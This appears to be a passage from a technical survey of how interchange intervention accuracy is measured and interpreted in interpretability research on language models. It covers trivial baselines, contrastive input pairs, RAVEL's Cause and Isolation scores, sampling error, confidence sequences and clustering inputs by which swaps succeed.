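| Share of pairs that should change | Swap h1 | Swap nothing | Swap the whole layer |
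|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| 25% (all 16 pairs) | 93.75% | 75% | 75% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 50% | 75% |
| 100% | 75% | 0% | 75% |

In the top row, h1 has a perfect score, but so does swapping nothing. In the bottom row, h1 does no better than swapping the whole layer. An alignment's score therefore means little without the scores of both trivial swaps on the same pairs.

### What the trivial swaps score in practice

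The trivial scores, from swapping nothing or swapping a whole layer, vary a lot between tasks. In the version of hierarchical equality with three shapes, each pair of objects matches in a third of the inputs. A random base and source have different values of "first pair matches" with probability 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and every such difference should flip the output. Swapping nothing therefore scores 5/9, or about 56%. Swapping a whole layer also scores 5/9, because it gives the wrong answer exactly when the base and source differ in "second pair matches", which also has probability 4/9.

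A score near 50% on a true-or-false task doesn't show that an algorithm is half right, because guessing would score about the same. In their 2023 experiments on hierarchical equality, Geiger and colleagues tested an algorithm that only copies the first object, and it scored between 49% and 55% in every layer.

In some tasks, the score is already perfect when nothing is swapped. For the task where GPT-2 completes the sentence about Mary and John, *MIB*'s algorithm has one variable for the position of the repeated name and another for which name it is. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* reports IIA for both variables, with DAS retrained for the comparison.

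| Swap in GPT-2 | Position of the repeated name | Which name it is |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33.3% | 100.0% |
| A random subspace | 40.5% | 99.4% |
| The whole vector | 77.2% | 95.7% |
| Directions learned by DAS | 79.0% | 98.8% |

A subspace is a set of directions in the space of activations. Changing which name is repeated never changes the algorithm's preferred answer, so the answer should stay the same for every pair in the right-hand column. DAS scores 98.8% there, which is lower than the score for swapping nothing. For the position variable, DAS scores far above the 33.3% for swapping nothing, but only 1.8 points above swapping the whole vector. Most of that score is therefore not evidence that DAS has separated position from everything else at that place in the network.

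The graded error that *MIB* uses for this task is more informative about the name variable. The error is 5.39 when nothing is swapped, and the published error for DAS is 2.08. The DAS swap moves the gap between the two names' logits towards the predicted value, even though the preferred name stays the same.

In two-digit addition, a chance-level score can easily look like partial success. Half of *MIB*'s pairs use a random source, and about half of those swaps should change the answer. In the other half of the pairs, the swap should always change the answer, as with 17 + 75 and 11 + 71, where the tens digits are the same but the carry differs. Swapping nothing should therefore score about 25%, since the answer should stay the same in only about a quarter of all pairs. In Gemma-2 2B, DAS scores 35% for the carry variable at its best layer, and so does swapping the whole vector. *MIB* treats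 these results as chance. In the larger Llama-3.1 8B, DAS reaches 65% and swapping the whole vector reaches 45%, so this model may represent the carry, although *MIB* calls even this only a faint sign of success.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) also looks for a carry variable, in four-digit problems, but uses only pairs in which the carry differs. Swapping nothing would score zero on these pairs. The learned swap scored 1.6% (1 of 64) in one checkpoint of the model and 12.5% (8 of 64) in another. It scored about as badly on the pairs used for tuning, at 3.1% and 9.4%, so the search had failed before the researchers tried new problems. The 12.5% would be hard to compare with *MIB*'s 35% even if the models and tasks were the same, because the baseline is zero here and about 25% in *MIB*.

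### Pairs on which rival algorithms disagree

Different algorithms sometimes predict the same change in the output, as with the copying algorithm for hierarchical equality. Suppose a multiple-choice question labels its four options X, C, P and A, and the second option is correct, so the model answers C. We want to know whether some part of the network stores the correct option's position or its letter. The table gives the predicted answers for three kinds of source question.

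| Source question | If the swap moves the position | If it moves the letter | If it moves nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same labels, fourth option correct | A | A | C |
| Labels K, B, Q and D, second option correct | C | B | C |
| Labels K, B, Q and D, fourth option correct | A | D | C |

Pairs that differ only in position can't distinguish the two hypotheses, because both predict A. If only the labels differ, the position hypothesis predicts the same output as making no swap. The two hypotheses and the no-swap case all give different predictions only when both the position and the labels differ. *MIB* uses all three kinds of pair for this reason.

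*Programmable Semantic Interventions* breaks down the scores on these pairs for Gemma-2 2B. The alignments are for the position variable, and each score is an average over three training runs.

| Method | Only position differs (50 pairs) | Only labels differ (35 pairs) | Both differ (37 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100% | 89.5% | 85.6% |
| *Programmable Semantic Interventions* | 100% | 91.4% | 79.3% |

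Both methods score perfectly on the pairs that cannot separate position from letter, but lower on the pairs that can. Testing only on the first kind would have made the problem look solved. Which method scores higher also depends on the kind of pair, although the six-point gap in the last column amounts to only two or three pairs.

The errors can also be informative. On 44 pairs where both the position and the letter differ and the two hypotheses predict different letters, the DAS swap produced the letter at the source's position 77.3% of the time and the source's own letter 5.3% of the time. Copying the whole vector produced them 45.5% and 13.6% of the time. Even copying the whole vector moves the position more often than the letter, which suggests that at this layer the model has mostly not yet turned the position into a letter.

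### Three ways to look up who loves what

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) presents a harder version of the same problem. It studies how language models keep track of which things in a text belong together. A model reads a list of people and the foods or drinks they love, then answers a question about one of them. Earlier research had found that models do this by position. To answer a question about Ann, the model works out that she is in, say, the second group, then looks up the food in that group.

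The researchers also proposed a lexical method, in which the model might carry the name "Ann" forward and look for the group that contains it. In a third method, which they call reflexive, the model could carry a pointer to the answer word itself, which works only if that word is in the text. The models they study read only from left to right. By the time such a model reaches "tea" in "Tim loves tea", it can no longer add information about tea to its activations at "Tim", so it would need something other than the lexical method to answer "Who loves tea?"

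They then designed pairs of inputs to separate the three:

| | Base | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| Group 2 | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| Group 3 | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| Group 4 | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

Without a swap, the answer to the base is tea. If the swap moves the position, the answer becomes jam, because the source question is about the second group and jam is the item in the base's second group. If it moves the name, the answer becomes ale, because Ann loves ale in the base. If it moves the pointer, the answer becomes pie, which was the source's answer and also appears in the base. All four possibilities, including a swap that does nothing, therefore give different answers.

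A list of two or three groups has at most three candidate answers, so the four predictions cannot all differ. Several of the studies that supported the positional account used lists of that length.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues used lists of 20 groups and swapped the whole activation vector at the last token of the prompt. Such a swap does not isolate any one variable, so only the design of the input pairs can separate the variables' effects. In Gemma-2 2B, position almost completely determined the answer when it pointed to the first or last groups. In the middle of the list, the positional prediction matched the model's answer only about 20% of the time. Many of the remaining answers matched the lexical or reflexive predictions, and most of the unexplained ones were items near the predicted position. The positional algorithm had done well on short lists partly because every group in them is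 close to an end.

They also compared each account with the model's full distribution of answers, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. A mixture of all three scored 0.95 on average. Position alone, the established account, scored 0.44, which is worse than the 0.50 from treating all 20 answers as equally likely, because it assigns all the probability to one item, which is often wrong.

### Adding a new kind of pair

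Two hypotheses would still have predicted the same answer on every pair in the original dataset. For example, the swap might move a pointer to "pie", or the model might have already looked up the answer, in which case the swap moves the word "pie" itself. Both hypotheses predict that the model will answer "pie".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed one word in the source to test whether the swap moves the answer itself or a pointer to it. In the new source, Ann loves cod, and the word "cod" doesn't appear in the base. If the swap moves the answer, the model should now say "cod". If it moves a pointer, the model should say something else, because the word the pointer refers to isn't in the base.

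At the layer the researchers had been testing, the model did not output "cod", which supports the pointer explanation. But that result could also mean that the model never outputs an answer missing from the base text. The researchers therefore repeated the swap one layer later, where the model has already looked up the answer. This time it output "cod", so it can give an answer that the base doesn't contain. The conclusion depends on both results, and the original pairs could not have provided either, no matter how many the researchers ran.

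A high score supports an algorithm only over alternatives that make different predictions on the pairs tested. To find useful pairs, a researcher has to write down the alternative algorithms first and then look for inputs on which the predictions differ. Some of those inputs may also push the activations further from their usual values, which can affect the score for reasons unrelated to the algorithm.

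### RAVEL's two scores

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) scores the two groups of pairs separately. It is a benchmark about facts that a language model has learned about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each of these has several attributes, which for a city are country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude.

Suppose an alignment claims to have found where the model stores a city's continent. With Paris in the base and Tokyo in the source, the swap should make the model place Paris in Asia. If the base prompt asks what language people in Paris speak, the same swap should leave the answer as French. The benchmark defines

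- Cause: among prompts that ask for the swapped attribute, the share for which the answer becomes the source's value
- Isolation: among prompts that ask for another attribute, the share for which the answer stays the same, averaged over the other attributes

The final score is the average of Cause and Isolation. This is the earlier formula with Cause as C, Isolation as K and p fixed at one half.

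The 2024 results for Llama 2 7B show why the separate scores are useful. The results are averages over the six city attributes, measured on cities that were not in the training data.

| Method | Cause | Isolation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | 42.2% | 35.2% | 38.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 23.7% | 81.9% | 52.8% |
| DAS | 73.0% | 51.3% | 62.1% |
| Multi-task DAS | 57.1% | 89.8% | 73.4% |

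Principal component analysis finds the directions in which activations vary most, and a sparse autoencoder re-expresses activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The sparse autoencoder's swaps had little effect on other attributes but usually failed to change the target. DAS usually changed the target but often changed other attributes too, because it was trained only on pairs where the output should change, and nothing discouraged these side effects. When it swapped the continent, the time zone also changed 62% of the time. Multi-task DAS, which Huang and colleagues introduced, also trains on pairs where the output should not change. Its Cause score was 16 points lower than that of DAS, and its Isolation score was 38 points higher.

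Averaging the Cause and Isolation scores can still obscure a near-total failure. On verbs, multi-task DAS averaged 49.5%, with a Cause score of 8.8% and an Isolation score of 90.2%, so it was close to swapping nothing. Ordinary DAS averaged 51.8%, but its two scores were nearly equal, at 52.3% and 51.3%.

The benchmark's main results don't include the empty swap, but we can estimate its score. Its Isolation would equal the model's ordinary accuracy on the prompts, which was between 94% and 97%. Its Cause would be close to zero, apart from pairs of entities that happen to share a value. The average of the two would be a little under 50%, or somewhat higher if many pairs share a value. Over all five types of entity, the whole-vector swap scored 40.5%, principal component analysis 39.5% and the sparse autoencoder 48.6%, so none of them clearly beat the empty swap's estimated score. Multi-task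 DAS scored 60.1%.

Later work has kept the two tests. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, includes both scores and averages them in the same way. *MIB* combines them into a single IIA by making half of the base prompts ask about the swapped attribute. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* adds a random subspace as a baseline. The table shows the scores at the best layer of Gemma-2 2B.

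| Swap | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole vector | 62% | 57% | 56% |
| A random subspace | 62% | 51% | 55% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 72% | 56% | 59% |
| Directions learned by DAS | 85% | 67% | 70% |

A random subspace probably changes very little, so it scores about 50% by being right on the pairs where the output should not change. Its score for continent is higher, most likely because there are few continents and many pairs of cities share one. The 67% for country is 10 points higher than the whole vector's score, and the autoencoder's 56% is no improvement over the whole vector.

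Researchers choose the mix of pairs for training as well as for testing. Li and colleagues, working on RAVEL with Llama-3.1 8B, trained multi-task DAS to isolate a city's language, and sampled pairs about the language and pairs about other attributes at a ratio of five to one. This ratio trains the alignment more strongly to change the language than to leave the other attributes unchanged.

Isolation also has a problem that no choice of weights can fix. It assumes that the attributes are separate variables, but a city's country determines its continent. If a swap changes Paris's country to Japan, a model that works out the continent from the country would answer "Asia", and RAVEL would count this as an error. Huang and colleagues found that some attributes, such as country and language, stayed entangled under all five supervised methods they tried, and they regard this as information about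 how the model organises its knowledge. A low Isolation score can mean that the alignment is poor or that the algorithm is wrong to treat the attributes as independent, and the score alone doesn't show which.

### New prompts and new entities

If an alignment captures how a network works, it should also succeed on inputs unlike the ones used to find it. RAVEL tests this in two ways. In one, the alignment is trained on half of the prompt templates and tested on others, with the same entities. In the other, it is trained on half of the entities and tested on new ones, with the same templates. The two tests can give very different results, as the Cause scores of multi-task DAS for Nobel laureates show.

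| Attribute | Number of possible values | Cause on new templates | Cause on new laureates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 4 | 73.0% | 78.0% |
| Field | 7 | 72.0% | 58.0% |
| Country of birth | 81 | 72.8% | 28.0% |
| Award year | 118 | 27.4% | 4.0% |
| Birth year | 145 | 12.3% | 2.0% |

Isolation was between 80% and 94% throughout, so the differences come almost entirely from the pairs that should change. For country of birth, a researcher who tested only new wordings would report success on 73% of those pairs, but the same method succeeds on 28% with new people. The method seems to have learned much more about the laureates in its training data than about how the model represents countries of birth in general. The attributes with few values transferred best, perhaps because the training set contains many examples of each value.

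*MIB* takes a similar precaution in the task about Mary and John, where its private test set uses names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

*Programmable Semantic Interventions* tests a different kind of transfer. The researchers learned alignments for the position variable on multiple-choice questions whose options were labeled with capital letters. They then froze the alignments and changed the labels to lowercase letters or digits, separately in the base and the source. When the source had lowercase labels and the base had capitals, none of the learned swaps produced the source's lowercase letter in 150 pairs. This is further evidence that the swaps move something more abstract than the letter.

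In this experiment, the trivial baseline of swapping nothing scored between 32% and 33.3% whatever the labels were. Swapping the whole vector, also a trivial baseline, scored 100% with lowercase labels in the source and capitals in the base, but only 4.7% when the base had digits instead. With capitals in the source and digits in the base, this swap made the model answer with the source's letter in 44% of pairs, although that letter wasn't one of the base's options. A baseline measured on one kind of input can be badly wrong for another, so researchers who test transfer need to measure the baselines again on the new inputs.

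Longer inputs can also change which algorithm fits. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues added filler sentences between the groups in their lists, the balance of the three mechanisms hardly changed until the text reached about ten times its original length. Beyond that, the lexical mechanism became weaker and the positional one less precise. At 10,000 tokens of filler, there was almost no positional information about the first half of the list, apart from the first group. An algorithm that closely fits short texts may therefore need different weights or different parts for long ones.

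### Predicting when a model will be wrong

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) located variables in Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ordinary inputs. They then tested whether those variables transferred to unusual inputs by using them to predict which ones the model would get wrong.

In one of their tasks, the model decides whether an item's price lies between two limits. The unusual version replaces the dollar sign with a lira sign, which doesn't change the correct answer but lowers the model's accuracy from 96% to 91%. For each new question, the method takes the value of the located variable and swaps it into runs on ordinary questions that the model answers correctly. If the outputs usually match the algorithm's, the model has probably computed the variable properly, and the method predicts that the model's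 answer to the new question is right. This is in effect an IIA for a single source input, averaged over many base inputs.

The researchers measured success by the probability that a correctly answered question gets a higher score than a wrongly answered one, so a probability of 0.5 is no better than guessing. They compared the method with the model's confidence and with a probe trained to recognise correct answers from the activations at the prompt's last token.

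| Method | Dollar sign | Lira sign |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the located variable | 0.907 | 0.856 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| Model's confidence (best version) | 0.804 | 0.631 |

The probe was the best of the three on ordinary questions but lost most of its predictive power when the currency changed, while the located variable lost much less. Across five tasks, each with two kinds of unusual input, the swapping method was the best predictor in eight of the ten cases. It was weaker where researchers know little about the algorithm. On ordinary questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it scored 0.785, compared with 0.810 for the model's confidence.

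This is indirect evidence that alignments transfer, because the study measures how well the swaps predict errors rather than measuring IIA on the unusual inputs. But if the located variables had stopped playing their role on those inputs, the predictions should have been about as accurate as guessing.

Huang and colleagues also compared the two measures across many candidate locations. On ordinary inputs, locations with a higher IIA tended to predict correctness better, but this relationship disappeared as IIA approached 100%. Some representations in early layers had a very high IIA but still predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes these early values easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly, so they carry little information about later errors. When two locations have a similar IIA, Huang and colleagues suggest choosing the one that better predicts the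 model's errors.

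## Sampling error, repeated search and what to report

After choosing which kinds of pairs to test, researchers usually run only a sample of those pairs. The IIA they report therefore estimates the average over all the swaps they might have drawn, weighted by how likely each was to be drawn. The estimate can be wrong if the sample happens to contain too many easy or hard pairs. It can also be too high if the researchers tried many alignments and reported the best.

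### How many pairs are enough

Each swap scores 0 or 1, so Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded numbers, applies. If the n pairs are independent draws, the probability that the estimate misses the true average by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²). To keep this probability at or below δ, we need

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is about 3.689. Estimating the true average to within 5 points (ε = 0.05) requires 738 pairs, and estimating it to within 1 point requires 18,445, about 25 times as many.

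Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable case, which for yes-or-no scores is an IIA of 50%. When nearly all swaps succeed, an exact binomial interval is much narrower. If 980 of 1,000 swaps succeed, Hoeffding's inequality gives a range of 93.7% to 100%, while the exact interval is about 96.9% to 98.8%. Even a perfect score on a small sample leaves some doubt. With 50 successes in 50 independent pairs, the exact interval extends down to 92.9%.

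### Pairs that share inputs

A pool of 100 inputs gives 9,900 ordered pairs of different inputs. If we put n = 9,900 into the formula, the error appears to be at most 1.4 points. But the pairs aren't independent. Each input appears in 198 of them, so one unusual input could make 198 swaps fail.

Pitcan (2017), in *Concentration Inequalities for U-Statistics*, explains how to get a valid bound for averages of this kind. If we divide the 100 inputs into 50 pairs with no input in common, the results for those pairs are independent. Averaging the results over every possible division gives the average over all 9,900 pairs, so the bound for 50 independent pairs, which is only ±19 points, also holds for the full average.

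The Hoeffding bound is conservative. In Pitcan's simulation, which estimated a variance from pairs of numbers, it was more than six times the actual error. The real margin of error is smaller than ±19 points, by an amount that depends on how strongly individual inputs affect the swaps. If the bases and sources come from separate pools, the guarantee depends on the size of the smaller pool, so 100 bases and 100 sources count as at least 100 independent pairs. Running more swaps on the same inputs reduces the error only up to a point, because part of the error depends only on the number of inputs.

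Many researchers estimate uncertainty with the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the results and measures how much the average changes. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, showed that resampling individual results can be seriously misleading when the data form a table, such as film ratings arranged by customer and film. Swaps form the same kind of table, with bases as rows and sources as columns. Suppose we run all 40,000 swaps between 200 bases and 200 separate sources, and success depends mostly on the base. Resampling individual swaps would understate the variance by a factor of about 200, making the confidence interval about 14 times too narrow. Owen instead resamples whole rows and columns, which slightly overstates the variance.

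### Checking the results as they arrive

The sample-size formula assumes that researchers choose n in advance. In practice, they might check the score after 100 swaps, check again after 500, and stop when it looks good. Each check gives them another opportunity to stop at a score that is high by chance.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses confidence sequences, which let researchers stop testing whenever they like. A confidence sequence gives a new interval after every swap, and there is a 95% chance that all of the intervals contain the true value. The simplest version divides the 5% allowance for error among all possible sample sizes, which makes each interval wider. After 738 swaps, its interval is ±10.9 points, compared with ±5 if researchers had planned to check only once, at that point.

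A second version uses betting. To test the claim that a network disagrees with the algorithm on 10% of swaps, a hypothetical gambler bets that the true rate is lower, at odds that would be fair if it were exactly 10%. If the rate really is 10%, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting money, so reaching that amount is good evidence against the claim. With the largest bet that Asiaee allows, each successful swap multiplies the money by 1.05, so 62 successes in a row are enough. The actual procedure starts with smaller bets and needs 64. The simpler version needs 889 swaps to reach the same conclusion because its width doesn't account for how little the results vary.

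Asiaee tested the coverage of both versions in 500 runs, checking the interval after every 10 swaps and stopping as soon as it excluded a chosen value. The 95% betting intervals contained the true value in 96.6% of runs, and the simpler intervals contained it in all of them.

### The MNIST experiment

The main experiment uses a network that recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset with over 98% accuracy. Its second hidden layer has 512 units. Asiaee made smaller versions that keep only some of these units, and tested whether each smaller version responds to swaps as the original does, so the smaller network serves as the algorithm.

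The reduction used four methods. "Soft interventions" merge units and use learned linear formulas to make up for the ones removed. Of the other three methods, one removes the units whose activations vary least, one removes units at random, and one sets units to zero by a pruning rule ("hard pruning").

For each swap, the experiment draws two images and swaps each remaining unit independently with probability p. The score is the share of swaps after which the two networks choose the same digit. Certifying a score of 90% requires the whole interval to lie at or above 90%. The table shows results for three of the methods with 256 units kept.

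| Method | Score at p = 0.1 | Swaps to certify 90% (simple version) | Swaps to certify 90% (betting) | Score at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft interventions | 98.4% | 1,219 | 93 | 55.9% |
| Remove least variable units | 99.0% | 1,141 | 64 | 68.9% |
| Remove random units | 95.4% | 3,549 | 249 | 52.1% |

The number of swaps needed for certification depends on how far the score is above the target. For soft interventions at p = 0.1, certifying 95% took 342 swaps with betting and 9,849 with the simpler version. Every swap means running the networks again, so this difference matters for large models.

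The score depended much more on how many units each swap changed than on sampling error. A swap changes about 26 of the 256 units at p = 0.1 and about 128 at p = 0.5. This increase alone lowered the score for soft interventions from 98.4% to 55.9%. No reduction could be certified at 90% when p = 0.5, and testing more swaps would not have helped, since the best score was 68.9% with a margin of 4.6 points. Hard pruning scored about 10%, the same as guessing among ten digits.

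The choice of agreement measure also mattered more under severe swaps. For p up to 0.2, three measures gave scores between 94% and 99%, with overlapping intervals. At p = 0.5, agreement was 67.4% when comparing the chosen digits and 57.8% when comparing the networks' full probabilities, and the intervals did not overlap. A claim that a reduction is "98% faithful" is therefore incomplete without p, and sometimes without the measure too.

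Asiaee recommends comparing two reductions by testing both on the same swaps and estimating the difference directly. With 256 units at p = 0.5, soft interventions disagreed with the original network 3.3 points less often than random removal did. The betting margin was 1.6 points, so the difference is probably real. The simpler version's margin was 6.7 points, which would have been too wide to tell whether the two methods differed.

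Researchers may also want to concentrate on swaps that seem likely to fail. This would normally lower the score, but they can correct for it by giving less weight to the swaps they draw more often. The corrected estimate is accurate on average, but in these tests the method didn't reduce the number of swaps needed. In a borderline case, certifying 90% took a median of 1,217 swaps with ordinary random sampling and 3,800 with sampling that was adjusted after earlier failures. Showing that a poor reduction scored below 70% took a median of 88 swaps with ordinary sampling and 118 with adjusted sampling.

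Asiaee states that the method certifies an estimate for a given metric and a given distribution of swaps, but does not show that the metric captures how the network works. The guarantee also requires independent draws. If all the pairs come from a small fixed pool, the interval applies to the average over that pool and may not hold for new inputs.

### Picking the best of many alignments

A search for an alignment often covers several layers, several subspace sizes and several random seeds, which determine where the learning starts. Suppose 12 alignments all have a true IIA of 80%, and we test each one on its own 200 independent pairs. The typical error of each estimate is about 3 points, and the highest of the 12 will be about 84.6% on average. If we report only that one, we overstate its IIA by more than 4 points. (The effect is smaller if all 12 are tested on the same pairs, because their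 errors then tend to go in the same direction.)

In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) measured this effect in ordinary machine learning by training classifiers on about 2,000 datasets. Reporting the best of ten seeds raised the score on 92% of them. The average increase was 0.045, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The increase disappeared once datasets had 5,000 examples, as we would expect if it came from noise.

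The best way to avoid the problem is to choose the alignment on one set of pairs and score it on another. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this for prompts, repeating the split many times and averaging the results. The winning prompt's score on the same questions used to select it was on average 1 to 3 points higher than the paper's reference. Part of that gap comes from the reference averaging over several good prompts rather than using only the winner.

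Another option is to divide the allowed probability of error by the number of candidates. With 32 layers, four subspace sizes and three seeds, there are 384 candidates. Testing each on 1,928 independent pairs gives a margin of ±5 points for all of them at once, compared with 738 pairs for a single candidate. But this works only if the researchers fix the candidates before they see the pairs. DAS learns its alignment from pairs, so it must be scored on new ones.

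The tables in Geiger and colleagues' 2023 DAS paper give the best of three seeds, measured on the training pairs. Taking the best seed is reasonable if the question is whether a good alignment exists, since a bad starting point can make the search fail. Scoring on the training pairs is a bigger concern, especially for BERT. In the hierarchical equality experiment, the learned rotation had at most 496 free parameters and 640,000 training pairs, so it had little room to overfit. The BERT rotation had 294,528 free parameters and at most 24,000 training pairs. Not all of those parameters affect the swaps, but a score on new pairs would be much more convincing.

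Sutter and colleagues show why it helps to report every seed. They tested five copies of the language model Pythia-410M, each trained from a different seed. One copy never learned the task, and they could not find a good alignment for another, probably because the alignment map trained poorly. The other three aligned perfectly under the most flexible kind of map. Reporting only the best score would have given 100% and hidden both failures.

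The alignment itself may also change from one run to the next. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) reports this problem in circuit discovery, which searches for the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour. Small changes to the data or settings produced very different circuits. A narrow interval around one alignment's IIA would not reveal this instability, so the whole search is worth repeating on fresh data.

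### What to report

Asiaee provides a short checklist for reporting results. Together with the other problems that affect IIA, it suggests that a report should state:

- where the base and source inputs came from, which ones the researchers removed, and what share of the pairs should change the output
- which variables each swap changes, how many it changes at once, and with what probability
- what counts as agreement between the network and the algorithm
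- the number of pairs, and the number of different inputs used to make them
- a confidence interval, the method behind it, and whether the researchers chose the sample size in advance
- every layer, subspace size and seed they tried, with the spread of scores as well as the best one
- whether they scored the alignment on the same pairs they used to find or choose it
- the scores on the same pairs for swapping nothing, for swapping the whole layer, and for running the same search on an untrained network

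## What lies behind an intermediate score

Even a carefully reported score can be hard to interpret. Suppose 78% of swaps succeed, the confidence interval is narrow, and the trivial swaps score much lower. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ask whether such a score means the explanation is mostly right, or whether it could still be completely misleading. The answer depends on which swaps fail, and there are at least four possibilities.

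| Explanation for the score | Swaps that fail |
|---|---|
| The algorithm holds for only some inputs | Those that involve the other inputs |
| The variable is too coarse, and this part of the network holds only a piece of it | Those where the missing piece matters |
| This part of the network holds a different, correlated variable | Those where the two variables predict different outputs |
| Swaps fail at random | No particular kind |

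More than one of these explanations can apply at once, since a piece of a variable is usually correlated with the whole. Researchers can't tell them apart from an average, so they have to look at individual swaps.

### Grouping inputs by which swaps succeed

Li and colleagues developed a method for this in their 2026 study. It has four steps:

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
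2. Find an alignment, for example with DAS, and measure its IIA.
3. Run swaps between every two inputs in both directions, and join the two inputs if both swaps succeed. Then look for large groups in which at least 98% of the pairs are joined.
4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

Finding the largest possible group would take far too long, so the search is approximate. It starts from each of the ten inputs with the most joins and keeps adding the input that leaves the group most densely joined. It then removes the largest group it found and searches the remaining inputs.

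Swaps inside a group nearly always succeed because the search selects groups for this, so the high score inside a group is not a finding in itself. The classifier is a better test because it shows whether the same division applies to inputs not used in the search. The features it relies on may also show what the inputs in a group have in common.

IIA can be higher than the share of joined pairs, because two inputs are not joined if the swap succeeds in only one direction, but the pair still contributes one success out of two to IIA. When 24% of pairs are joined, for example, IIA could be anywhere from 24% to 62%.

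### A place that holds only part of the variable

In their first experiment, Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on the rule (o1 and o2) or o3. Each input is a row of six tokens. The value o1 is true if the third and fifth tokens differ, o2 is true if the first and sixth differ, and o3 is true if the second and fourth match. The network was right 99.7% of the time.

The first algorithm tested was deliberately crude, with the final answer as its only variable. At one token in layer 7, DAS found an alignment for this variable with an IIA of about 78%. The inputs then fell into two groups, depending on whether o1 and o2 were both true. Swaps within each group usually succeeded, while swaps between the groups often failed.

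We would expect this if that place in the network held only o3. After a swap, the network would combine the source's o3 with the base's o1 and o2. The result would match the source's final answer unless "o1 and o2" differs between the two inputs and the source's o3 is false. If o1, o2 and o3 are independent and each is true half the time, "o1 and o2" is true for a quarter of inputs, so it differs in 2 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/8 of pairs. The source's o3 is false in half of those, so 3/16 of swaps should fail. That gives an IIA of 13/16, or about 81%, which is close to the observed score.

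A high score is stronger evidence in one group than in the other. When o1 and o2 are both true, the answer is always true, so swaps within that group should never change the answer, and a swap that has no effect would score 100%. In the other group, the answer depends entirely on o3, which differs in about half of the pairs. A swap that has no effect would score only about 50% there, so a high score in this group is evidence that the place carries o3.

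The researchers then treated "o1 and o2" as a single variable. Using DAS, they found an almost perfect match for it at a different token in layer 7, and a weaker match at an earlier place in layer 5. When they grouped inputs by the results of swaps at the earlier place, o1 was false throughout the main group. That makes "o1 and o2" false throughout the group too, so swaps within it should change nothing, and their success shows very little about what is stored there. A separate search gave better evidence by finding o1 itself at that place.

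Starting from the final answer alone, the researchers recovered every step of (o1 and o2) or o3. They conclude that the network uses this rule rather than (o1 or o3) and (o2 or o3), which always gives the same answer. The near-perfect alignment for "o1 and o2" supports this conclusion, since the second rule has no such variable. However, the reported searches cover only the variables of the first rule. A failed search for "o1 or o3" would strengthen the case.

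### An algorithm that works at the ends of a list

In the second experiment, Gemma-2 2B reads ten sentences such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answers a question about who filled a particular container. The experiment tests the positional algorithm, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues had already shown to fit well at the ends of a list and badly in the middle. Li and colleagues tested whether their own method would find this division automatically.

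Researchers copied the whole layer 15 activation vector at the end of the question, using 512 prompts that the model answered correctly. Only 24% of pairs were joined. Most inputs in the main group were questions about the first three sentences or the last one, while most of the leftover inputs were about the fourth to ninth.

A simple rule based on those positions also worked on new prompts. Among the prompts that the rule assigned to the main group, 90% of swaps succeeded and 81% of pairs were joined. A classifier that used sparse autoencoder features from inside the model did better, with 98% of swaps succeeding and 97% of pairs joined. This suggests that position doesn't fully determine where the algorithm works and that the model's activations contain more information about it. (A classifier can also raise these figures by accepting fewer inputs, so the number it accepts matters too.)

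Joining inputs only when both directions succeed loses some information here. A swap is supposed to move the source's position into the base run, so its success should depend mainly on which sentence the source question is about. A swap from a question about the first sentence into one about the sixth might succeed while the reverse fails. The method would then leave the pair unjoined, making the sixth-sentence question look like a bad input in general, even though it fails only as a source. Researchers can avoid this by also reporting the success rate separately for each base and each source.

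### Groups in which nothing should change

The third experiment uses the alignment that Li and colleagues trained on RAVEL to isolate a city's language in Llama-3.1 8B. On held-out data, its IIA was 14.3%, and about 10% of pairs were joined. IIA was about 98% within each of two groups, one of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities. Swaps among the remaining cities mostly failed.

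Li and colleagues conclude that the alignment separates a few major languages but does not represent language in general. The 98% is weak evidence even for the first part of that. If two cities share a language, swapping the language should leave the answer unchanged, and the researchers had already removed the prompts that the model gets wrong. A swap that did nothing would therefore score 100% within every language and fail on every pair with different languages. English and Spanish could stand out just because many cities in the data have those languages.

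The classifier also leaves open whether the swapped directions carry the language. It predicted the groups with 90% accuracy from features of the model's activations, which shows only that the language can be read from those activations. A probe would show the same.

The main group in the list experiment had a similar score but is much better evidence. If its four positions were equally common, the base and source would share a position in a quarter of pairs, so swapping nothing would score about 25%, compared with the 90% that the position rule achieved. Researchers should therefore check how often a group's swaps were supposed to change the output before drawing conclusions from a high score.

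### Using different algorithms for different inputs

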